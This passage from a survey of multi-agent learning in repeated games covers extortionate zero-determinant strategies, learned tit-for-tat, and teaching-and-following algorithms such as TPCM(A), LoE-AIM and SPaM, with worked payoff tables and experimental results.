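Both sides measure how much a player earns above the mutual-defection payoff of 1. If the extortion factor χ (chi) is 3, the leader's gain is three times the partner's whatever the partner does, even if the partner has a longer memory.

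The table shows how this works for a strategy with an extortion factor of 3. The imbalance, (leader's payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1), measures how far a single round departs from the relation.

| Last round | Leader's and partner's payoffs | Imbalance | Chance that the leader cooperates next | Change from last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
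| Only the leader cooperated | 0, 5 | −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 5, 0 | +7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the change from the leader's last move to its chance of cooperating next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row, this change is the imbalance divided by 26. The leader's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so over a long game these changes must average zero. The imbalances must then average zero too, which is the relation the leader wants to enforce. Press and Dyson derive the same result from a determinant that equals zero, so they call these strategies "zero-determinant".

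The partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the leader's by three times as much, so its best response is always to cooperate. The leader then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average and defects in the other 4. The partner earns 3 × 7/11 = 1.91 per round, and the leader earns (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11 = 3.73, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

For other extortion factors, the most the players can earn is

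s₁ = (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ) and s₂ = (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ)

With χ = 1, both players get 3. Tit-for-tat is one of the strategies with this factor. As χ grows, the leader's maximum payoff approaches 4.33 while the partner's falls towards 1, where the partner has nothing to gain by cooperating.

A partner still has to learn to cooperate fully. Press and Dyson simulated partners that started by always defecting and improved their own payoff in small steps. With an extortion factor of 5, all the partners reached the maximum, which gave the leader 3.94 and the partner 1.59. Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens.

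Related strategies let a leader fix the partner's payoff at any value between 1 and 3. For instance, a leader that cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes in the table gives the partner an average of exactly 2, whatever the partner does. By slowly changing the partner's payoff, a leader could reward almost any pattern of behaviour. The leader can't fix its own payoff in the same way.

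Extortion is less effective against a partner that understands it. Press and Dyson compare this case to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. With an extortion factor of 3, a partner that defects forever loses 0.91 per round, while the leader loses 2.73. The partner may hope that the leader will settle for less, but if the leader never changes its strategy, resisting only lowers the partner's payoff. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes how people respond to this choice.

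Some partners can deny the extortioner its gain without understanding its strategy. Tit-for-tat always equalises the two players' long-run average payoffs, and under an extortionate relation the payoffs can be equal only if both are 1. Young (2017), in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that tit-for-tat is also an efficient defence when the players move in turn. Two extortioners likewise hold each other to 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) considers extortioners that can avoid this by recognising each other, but argues that the advantage won't last once their opponents evolve to counter the recognition.

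### Tit-for-tat in games with many states

The strategies above assume that each move is clearly either cooperation or defection. In most real situations, cooperation takes many steps, and a single step may be hard to classify. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) extended the folk-theorem method to games in which the players move around a grid, but its algorithm needs a complete description of the game.

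In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built a version of tit-for-tat that learns what cooperation is. They tested it in the Coin game, where two players move around a five-by-five board collecting coins in two colours, one for each player. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The two players do best overall if each leaves the other's coins alone.

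Their agent trains against copies of itself, learning a cooperative policy by maximising the two players' total score and a selfish policy by maximising its own. When it meets a real partner, it starts with the cooperative policy. For each of the partner's moves, it estimates how much more the partner stands to gain from that move than from the cooperative one, and adds the difference to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained (at least four times as much, in the experiments). It then resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

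Lerer and Peysakhovich held a tournament, with these average scores for the player named on the left:

| | Partner always cooperates | Partner is always selfish | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperates | 69 | −56 | 66 |
| Always selfish | 108 | 2 | 33 |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | −14 | 63 |

Selfishness earns more than cooperation against a partner that always cooperates, but half as much as cooperation against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat still loses 14 points to a selfish partner because it keeps giving that partner another chance. An unforgiving agent, which turned selfish for good after any departure from the cooperative moves it had learned, scored almost the same as a selfish player. Agents that train separately learn slightly different ways to cooperate, so the unforgiving agent treated harmless differences as defections.

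Lerer and Peysakhovich also found that the agent could teach selfish learners to cooperate. They paired the learners with three kinds of fixed partner. The learners learned to act selfishly with a selfish partner and exploited one that always cooperated, but they learned to cooperate with one that played tit-for-tat.

Later work has reduced what such an agent needs to observe. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), Peysakhovich and Lerer had the agent use its own past rewards to decide whether to cooperate when its partner's moves are hidden. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model learned tit-for-tat through training, without anyone writing in the rule, both in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game about dividing coins.

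*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to see the partner's rewards, even in training. The agent predicts how the partner will respond to each of its actions, then estimates how good the result is for the partner by applying its own value estimates with the roles reversed. This assumes that the partner wants roughly what the agent would want in its place, although the exact values needn't match. The agent's cooperative policy adds the partner's estimated value to its own, while its punishing policy subtracts it. When the partner's moves have left the agent too far below what it expected from a cooperator, it switches to punishment for a fixed number of steps.

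Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a learner trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. In their prisoner's dilemma, two PPO learners ended in mutual defection, with a combined payoff of 2 out of a possible 6. When the agent always cooperated, the PPO learner exploited it, earning 3.7 to the agent's 0.7. When the agent could switch to punishment, the combined payoff rose to 5.99, even when the agent was still learning both of its policies during the game.

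Punishment helped less in a game where the players also had to divide work. Apples grew only if someone cleaned a river, which earned nothing, and either player could zap the other out of action for five rounds. Two PPO learners averaged a combined 14, a learner and the punishing agent 16, and a learner and the agent that always cooperated 18. These differences may be due to chance, because each pairing had only five runs and the results varied widely. Punishment also has a drawback in this game, because a player who has just been zapped can't clean the river.

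## Testing the partner first: targeted optimality with a safety guarantee

Bully and Godfather use the same strategy against every partner, so each does badly against some of them. In chicken, for example, a player should defect against a simple learner, which will give way, but cooperate with a partner that always defects, so it needs to be able to tell the two apart.

Powers and colleagues therefore want a player to find out what its partner is like before it settles on a strategy. It can't do this for every partner. If a partner's next move can depend in any way on the whole history of play, each history occurs only once, so the player can't use past play to predict the next move. The designer therefore has to guess which kinds of partner are likely and build a program that plays well against those. The program also needs a safety guarantee in case the guess is wrong, and a way to cooperate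 with copies of itself. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) describes the same choice as one between exploiting, cooperating and ensuring safety.

### Three guarantees

For two-player games, Powers and colleagues turn this into three requirements, each of which the program must meet with high probability. The first two also allow a small margin of error, ε.

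- **Targeted optimality:** against any partner in a chosen class, the target set, the program's average payoff is within ε of what a best response to that partner would earn.
- **Safety:** against any partner at all, its average payoff is within ε of its security level.
- **Efficient self-play:** when two copies of the program meet, no other outcome would pay one of them more without paying the other less.

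In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies that always defect would be safe but not efficient, since both would earn more by cooperating.

No program can guarantee targeted optimality from the first round. Powers and colleagues imagine two partners in the prisoner's dilemma, both of which start by cooperating. One switches to permanent defection once the player defects, the other once the player cooperates. Always cooperating is the best response to the first partner and earns 3 per round, while always defecting is the best response to the second and earns 5. But the player has to move before it can tell them apart, and either move will turn one of them into a permanent defector, against which it can earn at most 1 per round.

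Under this requirement, a program may therefore explore at first and need only earn the best average payoff still available afterwards. The requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a program that provokes permanent defection in the first round and earns 1 from then on still counts as optimal. *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) suggests leaving partners that can be provoked this way out of the target set. The set could include only partners that ignore their own past moves, or only those that play every action with some positive probability after every history, since no early mistake against either kind is permanent.

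### How TPCM(A) tests its partner

The most complete program that Powers and colleagues built is TPCM(A), short for "Teach, Partition, Coordinate and Monitor", with the A standing for adaptive partners. Its target set contains every partner whose choices depend only on the last k rounds. It works in five stages:

1. **Teach.** The program starts with a randomised Godfather, which offers the partner a mixture of actions instead of a single one and punishes refusal. The mixture can pay the program more than any single action would. It also includes every action with at least some small probability, so the program sees how the partner reacts to each of them.
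2. **Signal.** The program plays one action for a fixed number of rounds and then another for the same number. A copy does the same, which is how the two recognise each other. A partner that tossed a coin every round would produce ten cooperations followed by ten defections only about once in a million tries.
3. **Identify.** The program compares what the partner did after the same recent history at different times. If the frequencies agree, the partner probably belongs to the target set.
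4. **Respond.** With a copy, the program agrees on a repeating sequence of moves that maximises their total payoff and leaves neither below its security level. Against a partner in the target set, it plays a best response. With anyone else, it goes back to Godfather if the teaching stage earned about what Godfather was aiming for. If not, it plays a best response to the behaviour it has seen.
5. **Monitor.** If its average payoff drops below the security level, the program switches to the strategy that guarantees that level. It also abandons a joint plan that pays less than it should, which limits what a partner can gain by faking the signal.

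PCM(A) is the same program without the teaching stage, and it plays the safe strategy with any partner that is neither a copy nor in the target set. Powers and Shoham's earlier program, Manipulator, also opens with a randomised Godfather, then either continues it or plays a best response.

### What it takes to learn a best response

The program learns how a partner with memory k behaves by counting the partner's actions separately after each possible history of k rounds. Suppose a partner in the prisoner's dilemma defects only if the player has defected in both of the last two rounds. Once the program has seen how the partner responds to each of the four possible pairs of its own moves, it can work out what any cycle of moves would earn. Constant cooperation earns 3 per round and constant defection earns 1. The best cycle alternates between the two and earns an average of 4 per round, because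 the partner never sees two defections in a row and so always cooperates.

The program does not need a longer memory than its partner's. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that when players discount future payoffs, at least one best response to a partner with memory k depends only on the last k rounds.

The trouble is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If each player has two actions, there are 4 possible histories of one round, 16 of two rounds and about a million of ten rounds. Powers and colleagues argue that a program can't avoid exploring exponentially many of them, because the partner may do something desirable after only one, much as a combination lock opens for only one sequence. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) supports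 this by proving that for any learning method, even one that knows k, there is some game and some partner for which the learner's total shortfall from the best response grows exponentially with k.

Partners that respond to their own past moves can take even longer to identify. Powers and Shoham describe one that cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects whenever the player has just defected. After a round in which only the player cooperated, it cooperates with a tiny probability δ. The player needs about 1/δ attempts at cooperation to distinguish this partner from one that always defects.

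In the worst case, the time needed to see a particular history once is proportional to (1/λ) raised to the number of histories, where λ is the smallest nonzero probability that the partner gives to any action. If each player has two actions and λ = 0.1, this factor is 10,000 for a memory of one round and 10¹⁶ for a memory of two. Powers and colleagues call the assumptions behind this bound extremely pessimistic and expect small values of k to be manageable in practice.

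Powers and colleagues left a stronger kind of regret to future work, one that accounts for how the partner would have reacted to different play. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) define such a measure in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* and prove that here, too, players can't generally keep regret low without limits on memory.

### Tests across many games

Powers and colleagues tested their programs on GAMUT, software that generates random games from 34 basic classes. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, but only the last 20,000 counted, so the scores leave out any losses from earlier exploring and teaching. In the two-player tests, TPCM(A) and PCM(A) assumed that partners remembered one round. Assuming two rounds improved the results slightly but made training much longer.

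Averaged over all partners, TPCM(A) did better than every other program in nearly every two-player game. TPCM(A) and PCM(A) both clearly outperformed older learning algorithms against Godfather and against random strategies that react to the previous round. The theory predicts an advantage against these partners because they all belong to the target set.

TPCM(A), the teaching version, did significantly better than PCM(A) against partners outside the target set. This is the main experimental evidence for adding a teaching stage, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from teaching. Some of it could have come from TPCM(A) playing a best response to unfamiliar partners that don't accept its offer, where PCM(A) plays safe.

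The signalling stage also helped. A simpler version of the program, PCM(S), whose target set contains only partners that never change, averaged 0.496 against a copy of itself in two-player games, on a scale from −1 to 1. The next best algorithm, a form of Q-learning, averaged 0.400. PCM(S) also did almost as well in shorter matches. When Powers and colleagues cut four-player games from 200,000 rounds to 5,000, its average over the last tenth of the rounds fell only from 0.272 to 0.259. This is weaker evidence that TPCM(A) could manage with shorter matches, because it has far more to learn about its partners.

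The tests of Manipulator show that exploring can interfere with teaching. Manipulator had the best average in nearly every game, but the original Godfather beat it in the prisoner's dilemma and in hawk-dove, a game much like chicken. Powers and Shoham attribute this to Godfather sending a clearer message, because it doesn't explore, and waiting longer for its partner to adapt. The same inflexibility hurt Godfather in games where a player has to adjust to its partner. Manipulator was less successful in purely competitive games, where no deal would benefit both players.

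All these programs must observe every move and be given both players' payoffs in advance. The teaching stage of TPCM(A) also works with only one partner at a time.

### Planning against a partner with bounded memory

A partner with bounded memory, whose moves depend only on the last k rounds, turns the repeated game into a planning problem for one player. The standard model for such problems is a Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions available in each state, and the payoffs and next-state probabilities for each action. Here the state is the history of the last k rounds, and the partner's response to each history determines the probabilities.

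*Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2013) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors against a partner that remembers one round. Suppose that after a round in which the player chose rock and the partner chose paper, the partner plays rock or paper with probability 0.25 each and scissors with probability 0.5. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, rock now averages 0.25, scissors 0 and paper −0.25. But the player's move also becomes part of the next state and affects what the partner does then, so rock isn't necessarily the right choice. Standard algorithms can find the plan with the best long-run average.

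The player usually has to learn the partner's habits during play. Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, designed an algorithm for this called LoE-AIM. Wherever it has not yet seen how the partner responds to a history, it assumes the partner will do whatever allows the player its highest payoff. It follows the best plan under that assumption and recomputes the plan when the partner's behaviour changes its model. This optimism makes the algorithm keep exploring untried histories as long as they might lead to a higher payoff.

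Chakraborty and Stone prove that in endless play, LoE-AIM either keeps learning more about the partner or settles on the best plan for what it has learned. If every history can eventually lead to every other, LoE-AIM finds the true best response. Permanent triggers violate this condition, so the algorithm does not solve the problem of the two opposite partners.

LoE-AIM needs no list of known strategies. Chakraborty and Stone present this as its main advance over the earlier programs, which they say look up stored responses to a fixed set of partners. That description does not seem to fit PCM(A), which also learns its responses from counts and covers every partner with memory k. The clearer difference is that LoE-AIM directs its exploration towards promising histories, whereas PCM(A) tries to sample all of them.

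They tested LoE-AIM in a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Against a strict Godfather, which cooperated only if LoE-AIM had cooperated in all of the last three rounds, LoE-AIM learned to cooperate after about 55 rounds. Against a lenient one, which required only one cooperation in the last three rounds, it took about 10 rounds to learn to repeat a cycle of two defections and one cooperation, which earns 3.67 per round, more than mutual cooperation.

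If the partner adapts, a best response can amount to leading. Chakraborty and Stone also tested LoE-AIM in chicken with each of two gradient learners, which adjust their probabilities in small steps that raise their payoff. In every run, the learner eventually gave way and LoE-AIM got its best outcome. Bully would have played for the same outcome from the start, but LoE-AIM reached it by learning how its partner would react.

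A player that meets many similar partners has another way to deal with irreversible mistakes. It starts afresh with each new partner and can use what it learned from ruining an earlier relationship. Chakraborty and Stone give the example of an auctioneer who sells repeatedly to the same pool of bidders. An extended version of LoE-AIM spends the first 20 rounds of each encounter building a rough model of its partner. It then looks for a similar model from past encounters and uses that earlier model for the next 80 rounds.

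Chakraborty and Stone's 2013 algorithm, CMLeS, adds a safety guarantee and needs only an upper limit on the partner's memory. It explores histories of the length the partner actually uses, not the longest it might use. If each player has two actions, the limit is five rounds and the partner remembers only one, CMLeS explores 4 histories instead of 1,024. Two copies of CMLeS are guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Two copies of PCM(A) would cooperate, but only because their designers gave them a shared procedure for coordinating, which Chakraborty and Stone chose not to rely on.

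### Exploiting a known way of learning

A player that knows how its partner learns can skip the identification stage and plan around the learning process. In *Playing is believing*, Chang and Kaelbling (2001) did this with hill-climbing learners, which shift their action probabilities a small step each round towards the action that currently seems best.

Their main example is matching pennies. Both players show heads or tails; the learner wins 1 from the exploiter if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A player who tosses a fair coin breaks even on average, and neither can guarantee more. Chang and Kaelbling's exploiter does better by repeating a cycle:

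1. While the learner mostly shows tails, the exploiter always shows heads and wins. The learner gradually shifts towards heads.
2. Once the learner shows heads half the time, the exploiter starts moving slowly away from heads. It loses a little, but the learner keeps shifting until it always shows heads.
3. The exploiter then switches to tails at once and wins until the learner catches up. The cycle continues with heads and tails swapped.

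The small losses in the second step draw the learner away from even odds, where the exploiter can win almost nothing. If the exploiter switched as soon as it stopped winning, the learner would stay close to even odds. If the exploiter knew the learner's probabilities and step size exactly, it would average 1/6 per round. In the experiment it had to estimate both from the learner's moves, and it averaged 0.08.

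Fictitious play seems harder to plan against, because it depends on the entire history of the game and the number of possible histories has no limit. Munoz de Cote and Jennings (2010), in *Planning Against Fictitious Players in Repeated Normal Form Games*, avoid this problem by focusing on how often the partner changes its action. In matching pennies, a fictitious player that wins by matching plays heads if it has seen more heads than tails, tails if it has seen more tails, and picks at random if the counts are equal.

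A planner that starts from equal counts can alternate between heads and tails. It breaks even on average when it shows heads. The partner has then seen heads once more than tails, so it shows heads next, and the planner wins 1 by showing tails. The counts are then equal again, so the planner can repeat the cycle indefinitely and average 0.5 per round. The partner cannot detect the pattern because it records how often each action occurs but not the order.

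The cycle may be longer in other games, but it always returns the frequencies to the point where the partner is indifferent, so the planner has only a finite number of positions to consider. Munoz de Cote and Jennings worked this out for two players with two actions each.

With more actions, the problem becomes much harder. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves that even approximating the best plan against a version of fictitious play is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. If the partner remembers only the last m rounds, the paper's algorithm guarantees at least half of the best possible payoff, and its running time grows manageably with m when the number of actions is fixed.

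They also consider a player that knows only a list of rules its partner might be using. The player prepares a plan for each rule, tries the plans and increasingly uses those that earn high payoffs. In a long game, this earns at least close to half the best possible payoff. The proof assumes there is a neutral action that always gives both players a payoff of zero and that clears the partner's memory if the player repeats it m times.

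The gain from such planning depends on the game. In small games with random payoffs, Ahmadi and colleagues compared the best possible plan with the best fixed mixture, which earns the Stackelberg value. The plan earned substantially more in games where one player's win is the other's loss, but the extra gain was consistently low when the two players' payoffs were independent. So in games with outcomes that suit both players, a leader that commits openly will often give up little by not deceiving its partner.

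### The price of safety

Powers and colleagues concede that a partner can exploit the safety guarantee. In chicken, a partner that knows the program will secure its minimum payoff of 1.5 should always defect, or "dare". The program must then give way almost every time to average 1.5, so the partner gets close to 3.5.

This means two safe programs can't be best responses to each other in chicken. Each could get about 3.5 per round by switching to constant defection, so to be best responses both would need to earn at least that much already. Together they would need about 7 per round, but the highest combined payoff in the game is 6. A designer who knew that everyone else used a safe program would therefore have a reason not to use one.

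Powers and colleagues reply to a broader version of this worry, that a partner outside the target set could take advantage of a program whose workings it knows. They argue that this isn't necessarily bad for the program. Where cooperation is possible, knowing how the program works may encourage the partner to coordinate on an outcome that benefits both. In more hostile games, the security level limits the program's losses. Chakraborty and Stone doubt that any program can avoid the problem entirely, since one that fully exploits some class of partners will be open to exploitation by another.

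The reply is convincing for assurance, where a partner that expects the program to respond well has every reason to cooperate. It is much weaker for chicken, because the most the program can get against a constant defector is its security level, which is only half the payoff from mutual cooperation. The first program that Powers and Shoham built to meet these criteria always gave way to their mixed version of Bully, and got the worse outcome in games like chicken. To deter such a partner, a program would have to keep defecting and accept 1 per round for as long as the partner held out, which would violate the safety requirement.

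## Teaching and following at the same time

Powers and Shoham's Manipulator teaches for a fixed number of rounds, checks whether its partner is responding, and starts to follow if it isn't. Crandall and Goodrich argue that switching roles on a timetable is not enough. A player that only follows can accept a good compromise but can't offer one, and a player that only teaches has the opposite problem, so a player that switches between the roles always lacks one of these abilities. Crandall and Goodrich think that people teach and follow at the same time, and they designed the algorithm SPaM (Social and Payoff Maximizing) to do the same.

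### Two scores for every action

SPaM gives each action a teaching utility, which estimates how well the action encourages the partner to cooperate, and a payoff utility, which estimates how much the action will earn. Any follower could supply the payoff utility, but Crandall and Goodrich used a version of fictitious play that considers the previous round and looks one round further ahead than usual.

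In each round, SPaM keeps only the actions with a teaching utility of at least zero, or the best teaching action if none qualifies. In the experiments, it played whichever of these actions had the highest payoff with probability 0.9. With probability 0.08 it played the action with the highest payoff overall, regardless of how well it taught, and otherwise it picked at random. If several actions punish the partner enough, SPaM therefore usually picks the one that reduces its own payoff the least.

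SPaM chooses its target outcome in the same way as Godfather++, by maximising the product of the players' gains over their security levels. While the partner has nothing to answer for, only SPaM's part in the target has a positive teaching utility. Once the partner has profited from departing from the target, the teaching utility of an action a becomes

T(a) = r* − E[partner's payoff if SPaM plays a] − P, where P = min(G, r* − m)

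Here r* is the partner's payoff from the target, m is its security level, and G is its guilt, the profit for which it has not yet been punished. SPaM uses past rounds in which the partner was guilty to estimate the expected payoff. An action qualifies if it leaves the partner at least P worse off than the target would.

### One defection, from guilt to repayment

In the prisoner's dilemma, the target pays the partner 3 and its security level is 1. Suppose the partner defects twice before it returns to cooperating:

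| Round | SPaM | Partner | Partner's payoff | Partner's guilt afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 5 | 5 − 3 + ε = 2 + ε |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 1 | 2 + ε + 1 − 3 = ε |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 0 | Cleared, since ε + 0 − 3 is below zero |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | None |

The small amount ε makes the punishment exceed the profit. In round 2, P is 2. Defecting qualifies because it holds the partner to at most 1, whereas cooperating would give the partner at least 3. The partner earns 6 over the first three rounds instead of the 9 it would have earned by cooperating. It could have cleared its guilt by cooperating in round 2, but if it keeps defecting, its guilt never falls below ε, so the punishment continues.

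Up to this point SPaM behaves just like tit-for-tat, but it also tracks its own guilt. If it defects by accident, it treats the partner's retaliation as justified and keeps cooperating while the partner retaliates. It earns 0 in that round, which clears its guilt, and both players can return to cooperating. After the same accident, two tit-for-tat players would keep retaliating against each other in alternate rounds.

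SPaM can therefore accept punishment as well as give it. But if its partner proposes a different target that is equally fair, SPaM can't learn to agree to it. Crandall and Goodrich list this as a flaw of Godfather++ and say that SPaM doesn't fix it.

### Results with other algorithms

Crandall and Goodrich, in *Establishing Reputation Using Social Commitment in Repeated Games*, first tested SPaM in a maze. Two agents start in opposite corners, on either side of a wall with four gates, and each tries to reach the other's corner. An agent earns 40 minus the number of steps it takes. Trying to go through gate 1, the quickest route, counts as defecting. If both agents try it together, they block each other and two gates close. If only one does, it gets through, and the other must take the longest route. Well-played rounds therefore form a prisoner's dilemma:

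- Both cooperate: 24 each
- Both defect: 15 each
- One defects: 30 for the defector and 8 for the other

This early version had no guilt account. It scored each step by whether similar past steps had made cooperation more rewarding for the partner, or defection less so. The other players were two fictitious-play learners. One counted only the current round's payoff, while the other averaged it with the next round's payoff, so delayed punishment could affect its choices. The table gives the average number of rounds until the players settled on an outcome.

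| Pair | Rounds | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPaM with SPaM | 84 | Cooperation |
| SPaM with the one-round learner | 731 | Cooperation |
| SPaM with the two-round learner | 965 | Cooperation |
| One-round learner with itself | 261 | Defection |
| One-round learner with two-round learner | 176 | Defection |
| Two-round learner with itself | 170 | Defection |

The same learners that defected against each other learned to cooperate with SPaM. But teaching them was slow, so a player might gain little from it in a game of a few hundred rounds.

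SPaM was less consistent with tit-for-tat. It usually cooperated and averaged about 21.2 per round, but the two sometimes fell into mutual defection or took turns defecting. The two-round learner averaged 22.5 with the same partner. SPaM inferred its partner's intentions from the gate the partner was walking towards. This version of tit-for-tat chose its gate before the round began and largely ignored such signals.

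The 2005 experiments used payoff matrices and the guilt account. Crandall and Goodrich paired SPaM with itself, with fictitious play and with WoLF-PHC, which learns slowly when it is winning and fast when it is losing. Each player took an action other than the one it intended 5% of the time. SPaM averaged nearly 3 per round in the prisoner's dilemma with all three partners. It averaged nearly 4 in a version of chicken where mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 2. With every partner, SPaM earned more than fictitious play or WoLF-PHC did. The comparison did not include Bully, which would earn about 4.7 in this version of chicken against a learner that gives way, by the arithmetic used earlier.

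The last game was the "tricky game", with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row plays a | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Row plays b | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

The target is the top right cell. The column player can gain 1 by switching to a, and the row player can punish the switch by playing b. The column player then defends itself by playing b and gets 1, which is 1 less than its target payoff. One round of punishment only cancels the gain and leaves guilt of ε, so SPaM punishes for a second round. SPaM outscored both learners in both roles, even though the learners' short memories made them miss some of these punishments.

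In other games, the guilt account shortens punishment. Crandall and Goodrich report that in battle of the sexes, a game like the one about the two friends and their restaurants, Godfather++ needs three rounds of punishment while SPaM typically needs none. A friend who goes to the wrong restaurant eats alone, so they usually gain nothing that punishment would need to take back. SPaM also waits for both players to complete each step of a turn-taking plan before moving to the next, which Godfather++ does not specify.

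SPaM's main weakness is with partners that never change. In the version of chicken above, a partner that always defects would never clear its guilt. SPaM would defect in about 91% of rounds and average only 0.18, ignoring errors, when it could get 2 by always giving way. Crandall and Goodrich considered having SPaM follow more often when teaching fails, but found no way to do this without making it worse at teaching slow learners. *Learning Successful Strategies in Repeated General-Sum Games* (Crandall, 2005) describes the work on SPaM as preliminary.

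### Teaching first and following if it fails

Knobbout and Vreeswijk (2011), in *Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following*, separate teaching from following. They argue that a player in an infinitely repeated game has little to lose by trying to teach first, because a failed attempt does not affect its long-run average payoff.

Their rule builds on targeted optimality, which guarantees that a player earns nearly a best-response payoff against a chosen class of partners. The player starts with a teaching strategy that meets this standard for one class. If its average payoff falls short after a reasonable time, it switches to a following strategy that meets the standard for another class.

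The combination must also be self-teachable, meaning that the teaching strategy can teach the following strategy, and the following strategy can learn to answer the teaching strategy. Finally, the payoff the player can count on from successful teaching must be at least as high as from successful following.

Knobbout and Vreeswijk's own algorithm teaches with Bully, then acts as a follower using AWESOME, which learns a best response to any fixed strategy and reaches a Nash equilibrium against itself. Bully repeats a single action, which is about the easiest strategy for a partner to learn, so it can teach a very broad class of learners, including fictitious play and no-regret learners.

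They prove that if one copy of a self-teachable player keeps teaching and the other keeps following, the two converge to a Nash equilibrium. Neither could gain more than a small margin by changing its strategy, and that margin can shrink to zero. For their own algorithm, they also cover the other two cases. If both copies keep teaching, both must be earning the payoffs they aimed for by teaching, and threats of punishment can sustain that outcome. If both end up following, AWESOME's own guarantee applies. The algorithm therefore always reaches an equilibrium against itself if the margin is small enough and the game is one they designed it for.

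But an equilibrium can be a poor result. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully teaches by defecting, so two copies defect from the first round and never have a reason to stop. Each earns 1, while two copies of SPaM earn nearly 3. Knobbout and Vreeswijk's criterion also allows Godfather as the teacher, but the follower would then have to recognise a conditional offer, and AWESOME only looks for fixed patterns of play.

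Knobbout and Vreeswijk's algorithm does better than SPaM with a partner that never changes, because it eventually stops teaching and adapts. They acknowledge that it can also stop too soon with a slow learner. Once it starts following, it never teaches again.

### A game that cannot be taught

Some games leave a teacher nothing to work with. Knobbout and Vreeswijk give this example, with the player's payoff first:

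| | Partner plays Left | Partner plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player plays Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player plays Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The partner gets 0 whatever happens, so the player can neither reward nor punish it. The player can guarantee itself an average of 0.5 by tossing a coin. Knobbout and Vreeswijk suggest that the player do this at first while counting the partner's moves, then follow by playing a best response if the partner favours one side.

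They restrict their algorithm to games where Bully's action, against a partner that best-responds to it, guarantees at least as much as a follower can guarantee against a partner that repeats one action. This excludes games like this one, where Bully is guaranteed nothing, because an indifferent partner may choose the wrong side, while a follower gets 1. SPaM doesn't need this restriction. When no outcome gives both players more than their security levels, it treats every action as acceptable for teaching and only follows.

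### Is guilt a sound basis for punishment?

Knobbout and Vreeswijk object that guilt has little scientific basis, that it is often unclear whether a partner should still count as guilty, and that SPaM's behaviour can be too complex for a partner to predict.

Research on guilt as an emotion only partly answers the first complaint. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) links guilt to accepting punishment and making amends that require sacrifice. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) models agents that punish themselves and change their behaviour once their guilt passes a threshold. SPaM resembles these agents when it keeps cooperating while its partner retaliates. But the guilt it assigns to its partner is only a record of profit the partner hasn't made up for, whether or not the partner feels anything.

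Other algorithms that keep a running account provide better support. Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of tit-for-tat adds up what its partner gains by departing from cooperation. They prove that if an idealised version makes no estimation errors, and cooperation is worth enough more to the partner than punishment, even a fully informed partner does best to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) keep a balance of how much each player has helped or harmed the other. They subtract the agent's own influence on its partner because otherwise punishment could continue with no way to end it. The strategies in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) keep a tally of how consistently the two players' actions have matched and cooperate once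 it passes a threshold. In evolutionary simulations, they outperformed a range of strategies, including ones that remember only one or two rounds. But they ignore profit, so their success supports keeping a long-run tally more than it supports guilt.

The complaint about unclear cases is fair. If a guilty partner returns to cooperating in a round when SPaM cooperates by mistake, SPaM clears the partner's guilt without having punished it. Crandall and Goodrich chose this rule so that the partner wouldn't associate later punishment with mutual cooperation, but they concede that in a few games it might make departing from the target a best response.

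SPaM is easier to predict in some games than in others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner can usually predict it from its own last move. In the tricky game, the partner would have to keep track of its own remaining guilt, and the learners did miss some of the punishments. Knobbout and Vreeswijk's algorithm is easier to predict, but they report no experiments testing whether this makes it a better teacher.

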